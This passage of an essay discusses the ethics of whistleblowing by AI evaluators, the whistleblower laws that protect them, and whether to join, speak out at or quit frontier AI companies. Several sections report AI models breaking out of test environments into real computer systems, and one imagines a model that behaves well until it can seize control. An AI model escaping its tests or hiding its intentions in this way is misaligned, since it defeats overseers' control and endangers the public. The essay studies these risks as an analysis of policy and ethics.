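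Both accounts are easiest to apply to past events. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Christopher Wylie revealed that the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from about 50 million Facebook profiles. He risked being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but investigators could check his claims because the harvesting had already happened.

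An evaluator who forecasts a catastrophe can't offer that. Suppose she estimates a 5% chance that her company's next model will escape control and kill many people. De George's first condition would be too strict if it required her to believe that the model *will* do harm, because nobody would tell a nuclear engineer to keep quiet about a 5% chance of a meltdown. If we count a large risk as serious harm, she may go public once her managers and the board have ignored her.

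But De George would never oblige her to do so if his fourth condition required proof of the catastrophe. Nobody can document a disaster before it happens, and afterwards the warning would be useless. It makes more sense to read the condition as requiring documents that prove the danger, such as test logs, rejected warnings and calculations that other experts can repeat. Ford had such evidence in its crash tests. AI evaluators have no evidence as convincing for loss of control, so even on this reading the duty would arise less often than the stakes might suggest.

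Davis's account requires wrongdoing but not harm, and a frightening forecast isn't by itself evidence of wrongdoing. A company might have published the 5% estimate and asked the government for permission to continue. Suppose instead that it left the estimate out of a safety report that otherwise relies on the evaluator's tests. Her work would then be helping to mislead everyone who trusts the report, so Davis would require her to speak. She can also be sure that her belief about the omission is true by comparing the published report with her draft, though she might never know whether the forecast was right.

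That is a strong reason to prefer Davis's account for AI evaluators. But his account gives little guidance to people whose work doesn't contribute to the wrong, such as an accountant who comes across evidence of an escaped model. De George's conditions could apply to the accountant too.

Neither account gives much guidance on whom to tell. If the evidence includes instructions for making a weapon, publishing it could cause the harm the worker wants to prevent. The ACM advises members who find evidence of wrongdoing in confidential material to disclose it only to appropriate authorities. A regulator who understands AI would usually be the best choice, if the law protects the person who reports.

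### The law in December 2026

California's main AI safety law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. She can make it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate the problem.

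A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that courts could read this broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only part of a safety team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An older state law still protects other employees if they report a breach, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk. Contractors have neither protection, though AI companies often hire them to test models.

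The risk must also be catastrophic, meaning that it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. It must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. An evaluator who expects less harm than this would have to find a breach of the law to report instead.

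Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and show the reports to directors every quarter. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law for requiring a secure channel and for making companies tell staff about their rights. The law does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is little to a company of that size, but the employee can also sue for damages.

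Employees often can't prove why they lost their jobs. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, as Sayidali and colleagues report. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53 makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. An employee only has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. But the law protects only certain reports, and objections to a product launch might not qualify.

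It is sometimes unclear whether the law applies to a company. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, because companies rarely reveal how much computing power they use. The public also doesn't know how many people have used the protections. The attorney general's first yearly summary of reports is due in 2027.

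The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects more people, including contractors, job applicants, former staff, and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. A worker may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if a breach threatens imminent or irreversible damage. She generally has to suspect a breach of the law, but the AI Act makes this condition easier to meet because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. These rules may be of little use to an evaluator employed in San Francisco.

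The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. These protections would cover employees who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They write that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. SB 53 would have protected her only if she had reason to expect damage on a catastrophic scale.

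| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees who handle serious AI risks; other staff for breaches of law | Employees, contractors, former staff and others | AI employees, and contractors in the defence-bill version |
| Dangers that break no law | Only catastrophic risks | Generally not included | Any substantial and specific danger |
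| Whom they can tell | Government and certain people in the company | Employer, authorities and sometimes the public | Employer and government |

Congress could also weaken California's SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but their draft would also override state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so workers could lose its whistleblower protections unless Congress exempts or replaces them.

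Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then take the majority. The technology policy group Chamber of Progress is already urging them to set national AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

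## Whether to work inside AI companies, speak publicly or resign

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George's health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job, which supports them all, is putting a strain on the family. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the job will go instead to someone without George's scruples, who will probably speed up the research.

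If only results matter, George should take the job, since he would support his family and slow work on the weapons. Williams thought this answer came far too easily. He held that we are especially responsible for what we do ourselves, more than for what other people do when we fail to stop them. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, but if only results matter, he has to drop it because a stranger has different aims.

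People who fear advanced AI encounter the older chemist's argument in two forms. A researcher hears that someone less careful will take the job if she turns it down, and a company's founders tell themselves that less careful companies will lead if theirs drops out. Both cases differ somewhat from George's. He wants nobody to make the weapons, while many AI safety workers want advanced AI to exist eventually. He would do the weapons research himself, whereas a safety worker looks for faults in what her colleagues build. The older chemist also knew who would get the job if George refused, but a researcher with an offer usually has to guess.

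### Joining despite the danger

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepted an offer from Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its AI, Claude, and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team that studied how soon and how fast AI might transform the world, and how dangerous that might be.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself causes the disaster, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also doesn't think anyone has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. The most promising plan he knows, which he spent much of a year writing up, relies on luck or on getting weaker AI systems to do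 the missing research very quickly.

Carlsmith doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justify building it in these conditions. The only justification he finds viable is that someone else may build it instead, which is the older chemist's argument. He still supports international limits on all the companies, and he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own.

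Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic depends on what a leading company can do that outsiders can't. It can study the newest models and publish the results, show lawmakers alarming behaviour, and ask for regulation that it would have to obey. He thinks these opportunities outweigh the harm Anthropic does by speeding up the race, although he is less sure than he would like. He distrusts any version of the argument that assumes the company would act at crippling cost to its business.

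Carlsmith also thinks that whether a company does harm doesn't settle whether working there does. As a first guess, a new employee adds a little to whatever the company already does, so joining a harmful one does harm. But one person's work can have the opposite effect, and he thinks some safety researchers do good inside companies he considers worse than Anthropic.

Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed that he would need its approval to publish about his work there but could write about anything else in his own name. He says he would treat losing that freedom as a strong reason to leave. He leaves open what would show that Anthropic should quit the race, and one reader asked him about this. Another wrote that his essay reads like a full justification for *not* taking the job, and that he could have worked for an international treaty instead. A third thought he had simply weighed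 the same objections differently.

### Refusing to join

Joe Rogero gave the opposite advice in 2025. When software engineers asked him whether to work at a frontier AI company, he always said no. He argued that these companies mainly produce more capable AI, and that most of their safety work helps them continue without solving the hard problems. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models follow people's wishes, and this training made chatbots sell.

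He considered the usual reasons for joining and found each one weak:

- An insider could sound the alarm. But companies keep their most sensitive information for senior staff, a whistleblower can usually act only once, and outsiders may not recognise the evidence as alarming.
- An insider could steer the company. But she would first have to gain influence, then keep her own views, then push against the company's income, and survive the backlash.
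- A less careful person would take the job. But this helps only if she adds little to the company's progress and a lot to its safety, and if she couldn't do more good elsewhere.
- The job would teach her the field. But anyone who can get hired there can probably do good research already.

Rogero recommends working for government bodies, policy groups and independent research organisations. His advice is strongest for engineers who would make models more capable. It is weaker for people who would assess whether models are dangerous, because if they all followed it, companies would still release models but know less about them.

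Some philosophers go further and argue that safety work could do harm even when it succeeds. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. With the chalk she will climb higher and the fall could kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her. They think AI safety work is like the chalk if four premises hold:

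1. AI will at some point fail badly, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety work postpones the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the optimist's reply that safety could improve faster than the danger grows and so prevent the bad failure. Safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety takes very fine control, while a powerful system can do great damage without precision. They don't extend the argument to ordinary precautions such as sterilising a scalpel, which doesn't make the next scalpel more dangerous.

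Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne added a political version in 2025. On their argument, smaller accidents might frighten people into banning research on dangerous AI, so safety workers who prevent those accidents may also prevent a ban. It might therefore be better to let accidents happen and use them to campaign. Sterri and Skjelbred summarise and criticise this argument in *Automation and its Discontents* (2025).

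Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let people come to serious harm for such an uncertain benefit. They also doubt that an accident would work as a warning. Companies can present a small accident as a glitch that they have fixed, and a very large one may come too late. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was strong enough to take control, giving no warning.

The political version depends heavily on the chance of a ban, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people, and that safety work would lower this to 9% and also prevent an earlier accident that kills 10,000. Letting the accident happen would save more lives in expectation only if it had more than about a 10% chance of leading to an effective ban. If the safety work did not reduce the risk of the later catastrophe, any chance above one in 80,000 would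 be enough. So people who think today's methods are useless against superintelligence should find the argument much harder to dismiss.

The summer of 2026 provided some evidence about how people respond to warnings. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, but no ban followed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on August 28. An accident that killed thousands might produce a much stronger reaction.

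None of this would justify an evaluator letting a fault through. Other people rely on her to report it, and they haven't agreed to be harmed as a warning to others. At most, the argument gives her a reason to choose different work.

### Speaking while employed

People who stay at an AI company can still say publicly what they think. Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that people who fear AI usually say too little, especially in Washington. He says listeners notice when speakers seem ashamed of their fear and conclude that the fear is silly.

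Soares also thinks timid proposals look suspicious. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would mostly have required AI companies to file yearly safety reports. Soares asks why its supporters would want paperwork if they really believed AI could kill everyone. He thinks politicians concluded that big companies were trying to keep out competitors. A friend who helped draft the bill thought it failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations.

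His better evidence comes from a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly and a sixth gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who had praised it privately would do so in public. MIRI was also promoting the book at the time. Blunt warnings may be received better than cautious people expect, but this sample is too small to show that such warnings change policy.

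Soares was writing mainly for people who work on policy. A company employee knows more about the newest models but risks more by talking about them, partly because whistleblower laws protect only certain disclosures. It is safer for her to share her opinions than her employer's secrets. For example, she can say she thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe without revealing anything about an unreleased model.

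In July 2026, employees of the leading companies issued a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures by the end of that month and more than 1,300 by September. The signers wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that are "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

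The AI staff who signed the letter described in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) wanted governments to have the option of slowing AI down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter, so their employees risked little by signing. The signatures are good evidence of worry about the pace of AI, but they don't show how many of these people would criticise their own company.

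The letter could still make later criticism easier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A researcher who thinks she is the only worried person on her team will probably keep quiet. Once she has seen her colleagues' names on the letter, and knows they have seen hers, she can raise the subject at work without seeming eccentric. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

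### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon went further in September 2026. After three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, he announced on X that he was leaving the industry because both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but kept racing because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He also called on other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). David Robinson resigned soon afterwards.

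Coxon did not claim to have uncovered any particular wrongdoing. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that what he called excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing on. So he was calling it irresponsible to enter the race at all. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure, and that he thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

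Safety researchers had resigned before. In February 2026, for example, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left in the same week, Global News reported. This time, senior people who were staying supported much of what the departing researcher had said.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right that people there earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but, Stanciuc reports, admitted that it still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and might not be heading towards one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there that works on overseeing AI systems' thinking, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said researchers have no reliable way to align these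 systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Neither man concluded that he should resign.

A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year. This is roughly a hundred times the limit that Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests for people who live near an industrial site, and Hubinger was talking about everyone on Earth. But his number is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, while engineers can estimate the risk from a chemical plant partly from the record of earlier leaks and fires.

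Anthropic replied that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and that it has always been open about the benefits and risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its policy on when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. This reply addresses how Anthropic compares with other companies but not Hubinger's point about superintelligence, since a company could have the best safeguards in the industry and still lack a plan.

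That policy had become controversial. In early 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported that Anthropic had removed a core safety commitment. On November 18 the center released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The same article lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signers, and reports that the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause even if other companies did not. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, in its newsletter *AISN #86* (November 2026).

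People who defend working at Anthropic can accept much of this. Carlsmith had written a year earlier that a wiser world would not allow any company, Anthropic included, to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. But he rejected the conclusion that Anthropic should shut down alone, because some competitors say they will continue regardless. According to The Next Web, the November statement's signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. These groups could agree that Anthropic's warnings don't match its conduct, but they would disagree about which should change.

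The software engineer Bryan Cantrill made a different criticism, warning that insiders' fear can spread without evidence. Colleagues at an AI company read the same documents and hear each other's estimates, so a hundred people who all say 10% may have far fewer than a hundred independent reasons. Marks's remark about senior staff could be true because they know more, or because the people who rise at a company founded on fear of AI are those who felt it most strongly.

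People outside these companies share the fear. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% when the question mentioned losing control of AI. The survey shows that people outside Anthropic have reached similar numbers, but answers that double with the wording don't measure the risk. The incidents in which models broke out of their tests are better evidence, because investigators can examine the logs. The incidents show that current models can do harmful things that nobody asked for. Cantrill's warning still applies to the much larger question of whether a future model could take over the world.

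### What the choice depends on

**Replaceability.** If a company has a fixed number of safety posts and plenty of good applicants, someone who refuses an offer changes only the name on the door. If it hires every good candidate it can find, her refusal leaves the team one person smaller. Most cases lie in between, and economists have a standard formula for them:

reduction in staff when one person stays away = D / (D + S)

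D measures how strongly companies cut hiring when pay rises, and S how strongly higher pay attracts other workers. If D is 0.5 and S is 1.5, her refusal reduces the number of workers by a quarter of one worker. Nobody has published reliable figures for D or S among AI safety researchers. Frontier companies have so much money that D is probably low, which makes refusal less effective. But few people have the rarest skills, so S is probably low for them too, and their refusal has more effect. The same formula applies to engineers who would make models more capable, though Rogero would count that reduction as a benefit.

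Employees sometimes change a company's policy. Saunders and his colleagues, for instance, got OpenAI to tighten its draft policy on dangerous models. But Anthropic dropped its pause commitments even though it probably employs more people who fear AI than any rival. The public record probably understates insiders' influence, because a release that someone quietly prevented doesn't make the news, but it also omits objections that managers quietly ignored. An applicant can learn more by asking the team she would join when a safety finding last delayed a model, and by how long.

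Suppose a careless company working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one 10%. If the careful company enters the race to reduce the danger, and each is equally likely to win, the average risk falls to 15%. But competition makes both companies hurry. If hurrying raises each company's risk by a third, the average returns to 20%. If it raises each risk by half, the average reaches 22.5%, and the careful company's entry has made a catastrophe more likely.

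Nobody can measure how much another competitor speeds up the AI race. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and formed their own company in 2021, which added both a safety research group and a competitor. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic has in the past taken costly steps to avoid advancing the frontier, but by late 2026 it was selling some of the most capable models in the world. This makes it hard to believe that a careful company can stay in the race without speeding it up, though it doesn't show that the race would be safer without that company.

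Losing one or two researchers hardly slows the four companies in Olson's count, which employ more than 11,000 people, so a resignation has to work by influencing other people. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people within a day, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project without telling his colleagues why, and his departure had no such effect.

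A person who leaves also stops learning what the company is building, and what she can tell the public is out of date within months. Those who stay keep their access, and Hubinger's reply was striking because he still worked there. But their presence can make the company look safer than they believe it is. Carlsmith published his doubts partly to prevent this, but far more people will notice that a well-known critic has joined than will read why he is worried.

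Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. He did still own shares in OpenAI, according to Mills. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it isn't evidence that he is right about superintelligence.

People who stay and hold shares have a financial interest in the company's success. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Carlsmith planned to arrange his life so that he could afford both to leave and to see his shares fall. One reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why someone who would be judging the safety of an AI should accept shares at all. The question is fair, because being able to afford a loss makes it less frightening but doesn't remove it. A company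 could pay its evaluators entirely in cash. Promising the shares to charity would solve only part of the problem, because the evaluator would presumably want the charity to receive more.

These considerations favour different choices for different people. A researcher with rare skills, a written right to publish and no shares in the company has a reasonable case for joining its safety team. The case for joining is much weaker for an engineer who would mainly improve the product and hopes to influence policy later. Resigning in public makes most sense for someone who has little influence left inside and can tell outsiders something they don't already know.

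### Advice from people who doubt the largest dangers

Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone would think most of this debate exaggerates the stakes. The researcher in the earlier example saves 8,000 lives in expectation over her career. If the danger is a thousandth as large and she removes the same fraction of it, she saves eight. That is still a good career, but it gives her no reason to accept a job she finds repugnant. She would also have no more need to avoid an AI company than a car company. The benefits of AI would matter more relative to the danger, so slowing its development by a year might lead to more deaths than it prevented.

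Narayanan and Kapoor's view suggests working where people use AI rather than where companies train it. A security engineer could help hospitals and banks withstand attacks by criminals using AI tools, and that work would do some good whether or not superintelligence arrived. If she joined an AI company, she could concentrate on harms she can count, such as fraud and unreliable medical advice.

Cantrill's warning also implies that a frightened employee who speaks out should tell people what she has seen and how they could check it, and keep this separate from what her colleagues believe. A doubter would still expect her to object if a manager rewrote her findings to make a model look safer, and to resign if he kept doing it.
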